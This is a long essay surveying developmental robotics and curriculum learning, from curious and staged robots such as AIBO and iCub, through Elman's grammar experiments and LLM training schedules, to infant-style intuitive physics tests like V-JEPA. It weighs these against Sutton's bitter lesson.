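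Over 100 runs, the curious robot learned the interesting part about 2.6 times faster than a robot acting at random, and ended with a slightly lower error. In a typical run, though, the random robot was ahead for the first 3,000 actions, because the curious robot was still spending its time on the easy sounds. An experimenter who stopped after 2,000 actions would have concluded that curiosity was worse than acting at random.

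The physical test, called the Playground Experiment, put a Sony AIBO robot dog on a baby's play mat with toys to bite and to bash. The robot could turn its head, bite and bash, but had to learn that biting works only on something in front of it. It typically looked around first, then bit at the air, and later bit the right toy. Each run took nearly a day, so to get enough runs for statistics, the group built a simulation from several thousand of the robot's recorded actions and ran it 200 times. The simulated robot came to bite the right toy repeatedly in every run, and to bash the right one in 78%.

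Nobody had programmed these goals, but the researchers had simplified the problem. The robot had three yes-or-no sensors, the toys had printed tags that its camera could detect, and everything stopped moving before the next action. Practice was also slow. Oudeyer and colleagues estimated that the robot would need about 34 days to collect three million experiences.

The rule itself is a general method in Sutton's sense, because it contains no facts about toys or bodies, and more computation would allow better predictors and more regions. The rule might still be unnecessary if a robot could practise for longer instead.

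In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) trained a simulated robot to obey commands such as "push red cube". The robot was shaped like a small truck crane and had a camera of 16 by 16 pixels. In the main experiment, six verbs, six colours and five shapes gave 180 possible commands. The robot practised 60 of them, and the researchers tested it on the other 120. Its curiosity reward, unlike Oudeyer's, measured how far each new observation changed the robot's internal estimate of its situation. The robot also got a reward for obeying and a bonus for varied movement, and a "tutor" voice named whatever goal it had just achieved, even if it was the wrong one.

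| Training | Success on commands it had never practised |
|---|---|
| Full curiosity, 60,000 rounds | 85.1% |
| No curiosity, 60,000 rounds | 41% |
| No curiosity, 120,000 rounds | 80.8% |
| Full curiosity, smallest vocabulary (48 possible commands), 60,000 rounds | 29% |

At 60,000 rounds, curiosity seems to determine whether the robot generalises. With twice the practice, the robot without curiosity nearly catches up. Curiosity therefore saved about half the practice, and Tinker and colleagues conclude that it speeds up learning but isn't strictly necessary. The gain could still be lasting, like that of the designed learner without a floor, but testing this would require repeating the comparison with many more commands.

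With a smaller vocabulary of four verbs, four colours and three shapes, the robot again practised a third of the commands and did well on those, but managed only 29% of the rest. A richer set of examples improved generalisation more than curiosity did, which is closer to what a follower of Sutton would expect.

The robots also showed a pattern seen in children, who often say "went" correctly, switch to "goed" and then recover. When the researchers swapped the meanings of two commands, nine of ten robots first succeeded on them, then got worse as they learned the general rule, and then improved again. This is interesting as a model of how children learn, but it provides little evidence about whether the method makes better robots. Average success on the swapped commands reached only 51%.

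### Six months of infancy in four hours

The iCub gave researchers in the field a common robot to work with. The EU's RobotCub project began in September 2004 and ran for 65 months. According to IIT, the Italian Institute of Technology, the project had built at least 15 of the robots when it ended in 2010. RobotCub (2009) put the project's total funding at €8.5 million. The iCub is the size of a three-and-a-half-year-old child, has 53 degrees of freedom, and can crawl and sit up.

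*A psychology based approach for longitudinal development in cognitive robotics* (2014) reports the fullest test of staged learning on the iCub robot. Law, Shaw and colleagues modelled part of an infant's first six months, using 15 of the robot's degrees of freedom. At first they let only the eyes move. Once the robot could direct its eyes well enough, they freed the neck, and later the arms and waist. The robot explored whatever was new to it and recorded which movements produced which effects.

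The robot went from random movement to reaching, grasping and stacking objects in under four hours, though it did not learn all of this independently. The researchers taught the early stages of reaching in simulation to protect the robot, and they programmed the grasp and a button press in advance. They also set the order of the stages from a table of infant milestones, a kind of human knowledge that Weng and Zhang had tried to keep out.

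Unlike Cog's makers, they compared the staged method with alternatives. In one stage, the robot moved its arms at random inside a simulated womb for ten minutes and stored the positions in which it touched the wall. It later used these as starting points when learning to reach by sight. On average, its hand travelled 107.5% of the direct distance to a target with these starting points, 149.5% without them, and 179.5% when it had not studied its own hand either. All three versions trained for the same amount of time.

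The stages also reduced what the robot had to remember. In simulation, a robot that generalised from its experience created 19,244 rules about actions and their effects when it learned without stages, and 227 when it learned with them.

The gain at this scale is clear, but one of Law and colleagues' results suggests that a robot may not need anyone to impose the stages. When they left the neck free from the start, the robot learned little about moving it until it had partly learned to control its eyes. This order emerged without being imposed because learning to aim the head depends on knowing how to aim the eyes. Locking the neck for the first 10 to 20 minutes of an hour's training still made learning faster. The lock is worth having if every hour of practice wears out an expensive robot, but a designer who can easily run more practice might leave it out and accept the delay. Law and colleagues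 did not run the unstaged robot for longer to see whether it caught up.

### One skill at a time

By then the field had run many such experiments, but no robot combined them. In their early survey *Beyond Gazing, Pointing, and Reaching*, Lungarella and Metta sorted 27 studies into six areas, such as social interaction and sensorimotor control. Only two studies appear under more than one area.

Angelo Cangelosi and Matthew Schlesinger made a similar point in their 2015 textbook *Developmental Robotics*. Mark Stefik, co-author of the proposal for developmental AI described earlier, quotes them in *What AIs are not Learning (and Why)* (2024). He reports that they found most studies focused on one faculty, assumed the robot already had the others and investigated a single mechanism of development. They attributed this to the youth of the field and the complexity of working with bodies. Stefik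 adds that developmental robotics had not shifted to "big data" outside vision, used deep learning or built foundation models.

This is slightly too strong as a general statement. In *DREAM Architecture* (2020), the developmental roboticists Doncieux, Bredeche and colleagues already accepted that only deep learning had controlled a robot directly from raw sensor data, and that it needed a large enough training set. They saw a role for development in collecting that data. A robot arm that moves at random hardly ever touches anything, so a network learns little about objects from its recordings. They proposed starting the robot with simple built-in representations, letting it gather useful experience with them, and then training new representations from the raw data, so that the robot could eventually discard the old ones. This would be a good answer to Sutton if it worked at scale, because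 built-in knowledge that the robot later discards need not limit how low its error can go.

*SEDRo* (Pothula, Mondol and colleagues, 2020) explains why combining single-skill models is hard. The parts of a learning system depend on each other, so a mechanism that is enough for one skill may not work alongside the mechanisms for other skills. Cog's separate projects had the same problem. *SEDRo* also notes that physical robots are expensive and that it is hard to give two of them the same experience.

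### Thousands of hours of robot work

A robot foundation model is one large neural network trained on data from many robots and tasks, then adapted to new ones. Most current models take in camera images and an instruction in words, and output movements. They usually start from a model already trained on text and pictures from the web, so they can recognize a plate before they control an arm. Much of the robot data comes from people operating the robots by remote control.

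Physical Intelligence, a company in San Francisco, trained its first such model, π0 (2024), on about 10,000 hours of robot data covering seven types of robot and 68 tasks. In its technical report on the next version, π0.5 (April 2025), the company tested whether a robot could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen, which no developmental robot had attempted. The training data included about 400 hours of data from mobile robots working in roughly 100 homes, along with data from other robots and the web. Performance in new homes improved as the company added training homes. With 104 training locations, the model did about as well as one trained in the test homes.

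The failures in that report were often basic. The robot failed to open drawers with unfamiliar handles, its arm blocked its view of the spill it was supposed to wipe, and it sometimes opened and closed the same drawer several times while putting things away.

In November 2025, Generalist, another American company, announced GEN-0, a model trained on 270,000 hours of real manipulation data. The company was adding 10,000 hours a week. Error in predicting the next movement fell along a smooth power law as the data grew. Models with around a billion parameters stopped improving as data was added, while those with seven billion kept improving, so in this case the plateau came from the size of the network. These figures come from a company announcement, and lower prediction error doesn't translate directly into finished tasks. But the developmental projects lacked this kind of measurement at several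 scales.

Google DeepMind's technical report on Gemini Robotics 1.5 (2025) describes skills that transfer between robots with different bodies, so that one robot can do a task that only another had practised. This counts against the stronger claims about embodiment from Cog's day, because if a humanoid can use what a pair of table-mounted arms learned, each robot does not need its own period of childlike learning.

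These companies still use some of what developmental roboticists proposed. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence described π*0.6, which learns first from demonstrations, then from people who step in to correct its mistakes, and then from its own practice with a signal for success. On some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso, the added training more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. SAIL's trainers had also guided the robot by hand, then let go and corrected it, and used "good" and "bad" buttons to reward what it tried by itself. Caregiver teaching has therefore continued alongside large datasets, but with many teachers and without the slow development of a single robot.

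The rest of the developmental programme now gets little attention. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of more than 300 pages, has about a page on developmental robotics and a chapter of more than 30 pages on foundation models for manipulation. The survey lists reliability, long-term deployment and moving from simulation to real robots as particular concerns, so large datasets have not solved every problem.

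### Brooks and the missing sense of touch

Brooks thinks the companies are collecting the wrong data. In his September 2025 essay on why humanoids won't learn dexterity, he argues that human hands depend on touch, but most of the new training data consists of video and joint movements. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch. He describes an experiment in which a woman took about four times as long to light a match after researchers numbed her fingertips, although she could still see and move normally. Engineers have no tradition of capturing touch data comparable to the tradition of capturing sound that speech recognition built on.

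The espresso and box-folding results from two months later are a partial answer. Physical Intelligence's robots used cameras and simple two-fingered grippers without touch sensors in the fingertips, so vision can do more than one might have guessed from the match experiment. But Brooks was writing about human-like dexterity, and these tasks do not require a hand to feel an object slip between five fingers. A year later, *Physical AI* still treats where touch helps a dexterous robot as a separate topic.

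Even if Brooks is right, his argument gives the developmental approach little support, because a company could fit its robots with better skin and record the sensor data. The developmental robots also had limited touch sensing. Law and colleagues used the iCub's touch sensors mostly to trigger a grasp and register contact. Pothula and colleagues' simulated baby has 2,110 sensors over its whole body, but each detects only whether something is touching it.

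### Outspent or refuted

The best defence of developmental robotics is that nobody gave its methods comparable data or compute. The difference in experience is enormous.

| System | Training experience | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SAIL | About 10 guided trips, and 15 to 30 minutes of voice training | Follows corridors and 15 commands |
| AIBO on the play mat | Nearly a day per run | Bites and bashes the right toys |
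| iCub, staged learning | Under 4 hours | Reaches, grasps and stacks |
| π0 | About 10,000 hours | Manipulation tasks on seven types of robot |
| GEN-0 | 270,000 hours | Error still falling as data grows |

GEN-0 was trained on more than 60,000 times as much experience as the iCub gathered in Law's experiment. A person working 16 hours a day would need about 46 years to accumulate as much as GEN-0. Funding was also unequal. RobotCub received €8.5 million. CORDIS's *EU-funded project to teach robot toddler to talk* records a €6.2 million grant for ITALK, a four-year project to teach the iCub language. Physical Intelligence raised $400 million in one round in 2024.

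So these experiments don't refute the developmental methods. None of them shows a staged or curious robot that stopped improving after far more practice, which is the kind of plateau Sutton describes. Stefik notes that most of robotics hadn't moved to large datasets either, so it would be unfair to single out the researchers who studied infants.

But the shortage of data was partly a consequence of the design, which weakens this defence. A robot that must develop in real time, in one body, with a person beside it, collects experience only as fast as a child does. Companies got around this by recording many robots at once and pooling the data. Developmental roboticists could in principle have done the same, and Stefik suggests copying a trained robot's model so that later robots need not start again. But these researchers were mostly trying to understand development, and a large fleet of identical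 robots would have been an odd way to do that. Sutton's warning about methods that are hard to scale applies fairly well to the iCub experiment, whose stages and thresholds were set by hand, but much less to learning progress, which needs only a predictor and a record of its errors.

The reported gains from curiosity and staged learning come from robots that started with almost no knowledge of the world. Those gains may not carry over to robots built on current models, which start with a great deal of knowledge from the web. A robot that already recognises a cup may gain little from an early stage spent learning that cups exist, although it may still need practice at holding one.

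A fair test would therefore give two groups of the same type of robot the same pretrained model, hours of training and compute. One group would train on the usual mixture of tasks. The other would choose what to practise next by learning progress, or would begin with some joints locked. The experimenters would let proponents of each method tune it, and would compare the groups after perhaps 100, 1,000 and 10,000 hours, in homes and on tasks that neither group had seen. They would also have to count the cost of the remote operators and the people who design the stages.

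If the curious robots needed half as much practice at every dataset size, as in Tinker's small simulation, the gain would last and would be very valuable at 10,000 hours. If the saving shrank towards zero as datasets grew, curiosity would only substitute for data that large laboratories can buy. Pothula and colleagues proposed a cheaper version of this test, in which every learner would go through the same simulated infancy, from the womb to twelve months, and be scored with experiments that psychologists use on babies. However, actors have to perform each of the simulated mother's interactions for motion capture, so this infancy too would grow only as fast as people could make it.

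## Teaching neural networks in order, from easy to hard

Researchers who train neural networks in software can repeat a simulated childhood thousands of times, which nobody could do with Cog or the iCub. Many have used this to test the developmental idea that a learner should begin with easy material or limited abilities and work up from there. In the strong version, a learner that doesn't start small will never master certain things, while in the weaker version a good order only saves time or data.

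### Elman's grammar experiment

The best-known evidence for the strong version comes from *Learning and development in neural networks* (Elman, 1993), which trained a small network to predict the next word of sentences in a made-up language of about two dozen words. Sentences could contain clauses within clauses, such as "dogs see boys who cats who mary feeds chase". To choose between "chase" and "chases", the network had to remember a noun from several words earlier. The network was recurrent, meaning that it fed its own internal state back in with each new word, and this was its only memory of the sentence.

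When Elman trained the network on the full language from the start, it failed. Sometimes it made a verb agree with a distant noun and then got the agreement wrong between neighbouring words. He then split the training into five phases. The first had 10,000 simple sentences, and each later phase replaced 2,500 more with complex ones, until the last had only complex sentences. After five passes through each set, the network predicted well, even on new sentences.

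Elman did not think children get such graded lessons, because they hear all kinds of adult sentences from the beginning. But their memory does grow, so in a second experiment he used the full language throughout and limited the network's memory instead, erasing the feedback after every three or four words. He lengthened this interval in stages until the memory had no limit. The first phase now took 12 passes instead of five, but the network eventually did as well as it had with graded sentences.

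His explanation was that such networks learn by making many small changes to their connections, so they can't jump from one hypothesis to a very different one. The connections also become harder to change as they grow stronger, so an early mistake may become permanent. A short memory hides the long sentences while the network learns nouns, verbs and plurals.

Elman also knew that starting small can backfire. The "exclusive or" rule, for example, is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. If the experimenter holds back the case where both are on, the network learns ordinary "or" and typically can't correct itself later.

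### Rohde and Plaut's replication

In *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language* (1997), Douglas Rohde and David Plaut at Carnegie Mellon University tried to reproduce the benefit of starting with simple sentences and could not. They built six versions of the language. One had only grammatical rules, much like Elman's. The others added facts about meaning, for example that only people can walk something else, and that it has to be a dog. For each version, they trained 20 networks on mostly complex sentences throughout and another 20 that began with simple ones. Starting with simple sentences did not improve results in any version, and overall it made them worse. The disadvantage was greater when the relative clauses carried more information about the nouns they described, as they do in English.

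They looked for an exception and found one, in a language unlike real ones. Every sentence was complex, and the subordinate clauses had no connection with the main sentence, not even agreement in number. With this language, starting small cut the error from 0.105 to 0.064.

Rohde and Plaut also copied Elman's training settings, including his learning rate, which is the size of each adjustment to the connections. Starting with the full language still produced a lower error than building up to it, 0.088 against 0.107. With their own settings, starting with the full language produced an error of only 0.0042, about 20 times lower. Elman had tried several settings himself and seen the same failure each time, but his network probably failed because of how he trained it rather than because it had an adult's memory.

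In their longer paper, *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (1999), Rohde and Plaut again concluded that limited memory was unnecessary and became a hindrance as the language grew more like English. They argued that recurrent networks learn short-range patterns first and build up to longer ones without help, much as the iCub learned to control its eyes before its neck.

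### Curriculum learning

The weaker version of the idea became a research field of its own after Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, gave it a formal definition. Let P(z) be the distribution of examples z that the learner must eventually handle. At stage λ, which runs from 0 to 1, the teacher gives each example a weight W_λ(z) between 0 and 1 and draws examples from

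Q_λ(z) ∝ W_λ(z) P(z).

A sequence of weighted training examples is a curriculum if no example's weight ever falls, the variety of the examples (their entropy) keeps rising, and every weight is 1 at the end. The learner therefore finishes on the full mixture of easy and hard examples. Elman's five phases would not qualify, because he had removed the simple sentences by the end.

Bengio and colleagues compared starting with easy examples to a method for difficult optimisation problems that first solves a smoothed version of the problem and then gradually restores the detail. In one test, a network had to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. It did best when it spent the first 128 of up to 256 passes on simpler shapes: squares, circles and equilateral triangles. A network trained on both sets of shapes mixed together did worse, so the benefit didn't come just from seeing more examples.

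They also trained a language model on Wikipedia, starting with the 5,000 most common words and adding 5,000 on each pass. It overtook a model trained without a curriculum after about a billion updates, and its lead was still growing when training ended. But the lead was small. The average logarithm of the correct word's rank among the model's guesses was 2.78, compared with 2.83 without the curriculum. If these are natural logarithms, the correct word typically ranked about 16th instead of 17th.

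Experiments like these can mislead, because a researcher who tries many curricula will find some that work by luck. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) tested for this in *When Do Curricula Work?* by training more than 25,000 image classifiers. They tried 180 schedules for how quickly to add new examples, and ordered the examples from easy to hard, from hard to easy or at random. Many of these combinations beat the average run of ordinary training, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers gave ordinary training as many attempts and compared the best results. On one dataset, the best average result came from a random order.

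Putting easy examples first did help when training was very short or some of the labels were wrong. It gave no benefit over the full 17,600 training steps, some benefit at 1,760 steps, and more at 352. When Wu and colleagues scrambled between 20% and 80% of the labels, starting with easy examples helped by a large margin. At two of the noise levels, however, the best schedules never used the mislabelled pictures, which is closer to cleaning the data than to teaching.

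The gain from easy-to-hard ordering in short training clearly fades with more compute. This doesn't settle whether ordering helps language models, which usually see most of their text only once and learn from noisy web data. Wu and colleagues designed the two situations to imitate those conditions, but tested only image classifiers.

### Critical periods

If early learning is hard to undo, a bad start should do lasting damage. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) tested this in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* by imitating an infant's cataracts in an image classifier. They shrank its training pictures from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarged them again, which removed the fine detail. Later they restored the sharp pictures and trained the network for another 160 passes, as many as a normal network received. If the blur had lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the network never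 fully recovered, and its error could be up to three times as high. Temporary blur late in training did little or no harm.

Networks recovered completely from a period of upside-down pictures or shuffled labels, and even pure noise did less damage than blurred pictures. Achille and colleagues explain that a network learns nothing about pictures from noise, but blur wrongly teaches it that pictures have no fine detail.

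This should worry anyone who plans to copy an infant's limitations by giving a machine poor input at first. But the harmful blur was strong and lasted a long time, so milder early blur might still help.

Language gives a different result. People find a second language harder to learn after childhood. Children who stop hearing their first language can lose it almost completely, but adults who emigrate rarely do. Some researchers attribute both effects to a biological timetable, while others think they are a consequence of learning itself, much as Elman described. In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch on pairs of languages, keeping the amount of each language the same and changing only when the second was introduced.

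The models differed from people in both respects. They learned the second language as well or better when they were trained on it after the first than when they were trained on both from the start. They also forgot the first language when training on it stopped, however much of it they had learned. Constantinescu and colleagues then added a penalty for changing connections that mattered to the first language, starting partway through training. With this penalty, the models showed both human effects together. The researchers conclude that a critical period is not an inevitable result of statistical learning, but regard this as only weak evidence for a biological timetable.

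An engineer who wanted a human-like critical period would therefore have to add one on purpose. It would protect old knowledge but make new knowledge harder to acquire. That tradeoff may occasionally be worthwhile, but it is hardly a general way to build a better learner.

The two studies' results probably differ because a first language prepares the learner for a second, while blurred pictures mislead it about sharp ones. The "exclusive or" example also fits this explanation, because the missing case makes the wrong rule look right. The effect of early material depends on whether it misleads the learner about what comes later, and both easy and degraded material can do that.

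### How developers order training today

Developers of large language models do train them in a deliberate order.

| Stage | What the model trains on | What the stage is for |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Broad text, mostly from the web | General knowledge and command of language |
| Mid-training | A smaller, selected collection with more mathematics, code and other valued material | Strengthening particular abilities, still by predicting text |
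| Fine-tuning | Examples of requests with good responses | Following instructions and behaving as the developer wants |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks, with a reward for success or for responses that people prefer | Better reasoning, problem-solving and conduct |

The teams behind DeepSeek, OLMo and GLM-4.5 are among those that use mid-training, according to *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026). One reason for saving the selected data until late is that there isn't much of it. The mathematics collection in that paper holds about 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while even the paper's small main model was pretrained on 200 billion tokens of web text. Another reason is that networks forget, so recent material tends to have a stronger effect.

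A high learning rate lets a model learn quickly but leaves it jittering around a good solution, so developers usually lower the rate towards the end of training to let it settle. If the best data arrives only then, the adjustments may be too small for the model to learn much from it.

*Data Schedules* tested this trade-off in more than 250 runs. If mathematics makes up 10% of the material in the last part of training, a developer can put it all in the final tenth of that period or mix it half and half with web text over the final fifth. With the same amount of data and compute, spreading the mathematics out gave the lower final error on mathematics when the learning rate fell steadily throughout, but saving it all for the end was better when the rate stayed constant.

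Training worked best when the learning rate stayed high as the mathematics data was introduced and fell only near the end. In all 19 sets of runs that varied this timing, the best time to start lowering the rate was with 10% to 40% of the period containing mathematics remaining.

*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar interaction. Raising the share of selected data in the final 10% of training gave the report's best benchmark score when the learning rate had stayed high until that point and then dropped. When the rate had been declining smoothly all along, the same data made the score slightly worse.

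The very end of training is not always the best place for good data, either. *Straight to Zero* (2025) measured how well finished models predicted the batches they had trained on, in the original order. When the learning rate had fallen steadily to zero, the error was lowest on batches from slightly before the end. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) developed this into a method for placing data. It compared several training runs of one model, each with the same high-quality data in a different tenth of the run. The best position was where the error curve was lowest, which could be well before the end if the learning rate dropped in steps. The paper also predicted the curve from the training settings and used it to improve a model with 3.9 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens.

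### Sorting text by difficulty

None of these studies tests Elman's idea directly, because selected data is not necessarily easier or harder than web text. Researchers who have sorted pretraining text by difficulty report mixed results.

The result most favourable to easy-to-hard ordering comes from *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025). In three of its easy-to-hard runs, the model's performance peaked before it reached the hardest text, then fell. The researchers took the text used up to that peak, shuffled it and trained again. The shuffled version beat random training on the full dataset, so part of the gain came from leaving out the hardest text. But the ordered version did better still. The test somewhat favours ordering, since these three runs were chosen for their early peaks.

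*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) is more useful for judging the bitter lesson because it compares models of different sizes. The models, from the openly available Pythia family, learned from text either in random order or in one of three orders based on linguistic difficulty. They went through the same phases of learning whatever the order. Among the smaller models, training in random order was noisier and showed more signs of instability near the end, but these gaps were narrower in larger models. The paper suggests that order matters most when a model has little capacity to spare.

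A follower of Sutton would predict a narrowing. But it is weak evidence that the benefit disappears, because it concerns the stability of training, and a model can train less stably without performing worse. Sorting by difficulty also grouped the text by source, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

On small collections of text, ordering examples by their estimated influence on what the model learns has worked better than ordering them by ideas about childhood. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) reports that this approach beat random order by up to 12.42 percentage points. The paper suggests that the success may come from the dynamics of training rather than from any closer resemblance to a child's development.

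In reinforcement learning, one successful schedule runs in the opposite direction to Elman's, which started a network with a short memory and then lengthened it. *Train Long, Think Short* (2025) starts a model with a high limit on reasoning tokens and then lowers it. On a set of hard mathematics problems, this improved accuracy and shortened the reasoning. The pace mattered, as accuracy on these problems was only 9.8% when the limit fell too slowly.

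### Whether staged training supports developmental design

Staged training shows that the order of data can matter in large models, so it is wrong to cite the bitter lesson to dismiss all ordering. But it gives little support to copying childhood, because the stages come in a different order. A language model starts with almost everything adults write, from legal documents to physics papers, and then moves to a narrower selection. Bengio's definition of a curriculum requires the variety of examples to keep rising, so switching completely from web text to mathematics is close to the reverse of one. A child also acts and receives rewards from the first days of life, while a language model usually receives rewards only in the last stage of training.

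Developers learned by running the alternatives and measuring the results that mathematics should be introduced while the learning rate is still high, and that the best position for good data shifts when the rate drops in steps. They would presumably abandon the current order if another one scored better. A supporter of developmental design could reply that human education also moves from general schooling to a specialised degree. That is true, but the comparison is too loose to help an engineer, who could not have derived either finding from it.

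Sutton could accept most of this. People still decide which data counts as good, which is human knowledge of the kind Brooks pointed to. But researchers find the timetable largely through experiments, which they can repeat as models and optimisers change. It is less certain that the gains from today's timetables will last. The controlled studies mostly used models with a few billion parameters or fewer. Large developers use mid-training, but their use of it is not a controlled comparison.

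The most promising developmental idea here is to let the learner's own performance set the order, as Oudeyer's robots did. Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2009 that a learner should concentrate on examples near the limit of its ability. *EfficientLLM* (2025), which reviews ways to train and run language models more efficiently, covers methods that adjust the difficulty of examples to the model's current performance. These methods need a measure of progress but no theory of childhood, and the order can change as the model improves.

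## Building in what infants know about objects and agents

Building in core knowledge, unlike choosing a training order, gives a system facts about the world, such as that a hidden toy still exists or that people act for reasons. Sutton warned most clearly against this kind of design. It is also easier to test than most developmental ideas, because psychologists have already found ways to study what infants expect before they can talk.

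### The surprise test

In a violation-of-expectation experiment, an infant watches two events that differ in one respect. For example, a screen rises in front of a toy and then comes down, revealing the toy in one event and an empty space in the other. If infants look longer at the second event, psychologists infer that they expected the toy to be there. *IntPhys 2019* (Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2018) summarises the findings of such experiments. At two to four months, infants understand that hidden objects persist and that objects move along continuous paths. They understand stability and support at about six months, and gravity and inertia between eight and ten months.

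Researchers dispute whether this knowledge is innate. Luo and colleagues point out that infants might instead learn it very quickly from their first experiences by some general mechanism. If so, even children are not an example of built-in knowledge.

Looking time is also indirect evidence of what infants know. *Leveraging Developmental Psychology to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence* (Moore, Oakes and colleagues, 2022) describes a puzzling mismatch between looking and reaching. Infants look longer when a falling object seems to pass through an obstacle, but two-year-olds who have to reach for a falling object ignore the obstacle and reach for where the object would have landed without it. So a child can pass the looking test and still fail to use the same principle when reaching.

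### The case for building it in

The psychologist Brenden Lake and colleagues argued in 2017 that children learn fast because they begin with "developmental start-up software", and that machines need something similar. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long called for more innate structure in AI, wrote with Ernest Davis in 2015 that common sense involves many rare situations, which confuse machines but not people. A learner that depends on examples will have seen few of these situations, but a rule such as "solid objects cannot overlap" applies to all of them.

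Joshua Tenenbaum's group at MIT had the most developed proposal, an "intuitive physics engine" that works like the software behind a video game. To judge whether a tower of blocks will fall, the engine starts with a rough three-dimensional model of the blocks. It adds small random errors, because vision is imprecise, and simulates what happens next. It repeats this many times. If the tower falls in 70 of 100 simulations, the engine gives a 70% chance of a fall. *Dark, Beyond Deep*, a 2020 paper on common sense in AI, reports that this engine matched people's judgements well across various tasks, including new scenes with unknown outside forces.

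But someone has to program the physics, and the system has to turn a picture into a list of objects and their positions. Producing that list is easy for a drawing of a block tower and very hard for a video of a messy kitchen.

### Machine Common Sense

DARPA, whose speech competition gave Sutton one of his examples, began a programme called Machine Common Sense in 2018. Its first manager, Gunning (2018), proposed two projects in *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper*. One would build a system that learns common knowledge by reading the web. The other would build a system that learns from experience, like a child, and forms models of objects, agents and places. DARPA could check these models against what infants can do between birth and 18 months.

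DARPA did not require researchers to build the knowledge in. Gunning praised both Tenenbaum's engine and neural networks that had learned about falling blocks from video. He criticized Cyc, a 35-year effort to write down common sense in formal logic. He thought it had failed to become generally useful mainly because its black-and-white symbols never quite matched human concepts. Sutton makes a similar complaint about hand-written knowledge.

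Teams of engineers and psychologists built the systems, and separate teams tested them. Moore and colleagues, one of the testing teams, borrowed their methods from infant research. In their test of continuous motion, an object crosses a room, and in half the scenes it briefly disappears. The testers also varied whether the object slid straight across, slid towards or away from the camera, or flew in an arc, whether screens hid part of its path, and whether the system had trained on that object. Together these made 24 conditions, which helped the testers see why a system scored low. Developers could generate practice scenes only of physically possible events, and the testers held back some shapes and movements.

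In the results up to 2022, systems did worse on possible scenes when screens hid part of an object's path, and worse when objects flew in an arc. Every system was also more likely to classify a possible event as impossible than the reverse. A system that classifies ordinary events as impossible can catch most violations without understanding much physics.

Some entries used hand-structured designs. *Detecting Anomalies in Object Appearance and Motion Dynamics* describes one that followed objects with a tracker, assigned each a role and applied written rules. No final scores comparing the teams seem to be public, so it is unclear whether such designs beat learned ones. The progress that DARPA (2022) publicised was mostly in robotics, and ExecutiveGov mentions robots that grasped objects, adapted to obstacles and changed speed. These skills are useful, but they don't show whether building in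 an infant's idea of an object helps.

IBM Research's *IBM, MIT and Harvard release “Common Sense AI” dataset at ICML 2021* (2021) describes a test in which a model is shown an animated agent pursuing its goals, then rates how surprising the agent's later behaviour is. The researchers tried a model with planning built in, which inferred the goals that would explain an agent's actions, and a neural network that learned about agents from examples. They concluded that a model needs a representation of how agents plan, along with core knowledge of objects and physics, to reach human-level performance. But they allowed that these could be either built in or learned.

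In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) compared infants directly with neural networks and reported that the networks failed to capture what infants know about agents. But this doesn't show that much larger networks would also fail.

### PLATO: objects given, physics learned

In 2022 Luis Piloto and colleagues at DeepMind published PLATO, a compromise between building in knowledge about objects and learning it. They supplied masks that marked which pixels belonged to which object, so the network did not have to discover that scenes consist of objects. It could learn how objects behave from about 28 hours of simulated video. A similar network without separate representations of objects did much worse.

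That is a real gain in sample efficiency. The infant researcher Susan Hespos wrote about the work for a general audience in *Researchers trained an AI model to ‘think’ like a baby*, and still thought that no computer could rival a typical infant's common sense. PLATO also had help from perfect masks, which a simulator can produce automatically but which would be hard to provide at scale because ordinary video comes without them.

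### V-JEPA: no objects given

Meta's V-JEPA (Video Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture) receives no object masks and has no built-in physics. During training, the system hides parts of ordinary videos, and a network predicts a representation of the hidden parts rather than their pixels. The representation is a list of numbers that another part of the network, the encoder, computes from the picture. The encoder learns at the same time, so it can drop unpredictable details, such as the flicker of leaves.

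Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, gave this system the infants' test. They measured surprise as follows:

1. The encoder turns the first few frames of a video into a representation.
2. The predictor uses it to predict the representation of the frames that come next.
3. A slowly updated copy of the encoder computes the representation of the frames that actually come next.
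4. Surprise is the average absolute difference between the two. If the prediction is (0.2, 0.8) and the actual representation is (0.3, 0.4), the differences are 0.1 and 0.4, and surprise is 0.25.

The researchers repeated this throughout each video. In each matched pair, they took the video with the higher surprise as the system's choice for the impossible one, so guessing would score 50%.

V-JEPA scored 98% on the IntPhys test, 66% on GRASP, and 62% on InfLevel. IntPhys is the set of simple animated scenes made by Riochet and colleagues, and it was also the first evaluation for Machine Common Sense. A network that predicts pixels and two large language models that accept video did little better than untrained networks.

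V-JEPA was weaker on events that involve more than one object. A version trained only on tutorial videos beat untrained networks on object permanence and support, but showed no significant gain on collisions or solidity. Garrido and colleagues suggest that such interactions may be too rare in the training videos, or too fast for the system's frame rate. They also suggest that a learner may have to handle objects to understand how they interact.

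The amount of video mattered surprisingly little. V-JEPA still scored above 70% on every property in that comparison when trained on only 128 hours of tutorial videos, from a collection containing 15 years of video. However, this sample efficiency took a great deal of computation. The researchers kept the compute fixed at the equivalent of 30 years of viewing, so the network trained on the same 128 hours about 2,000 times.

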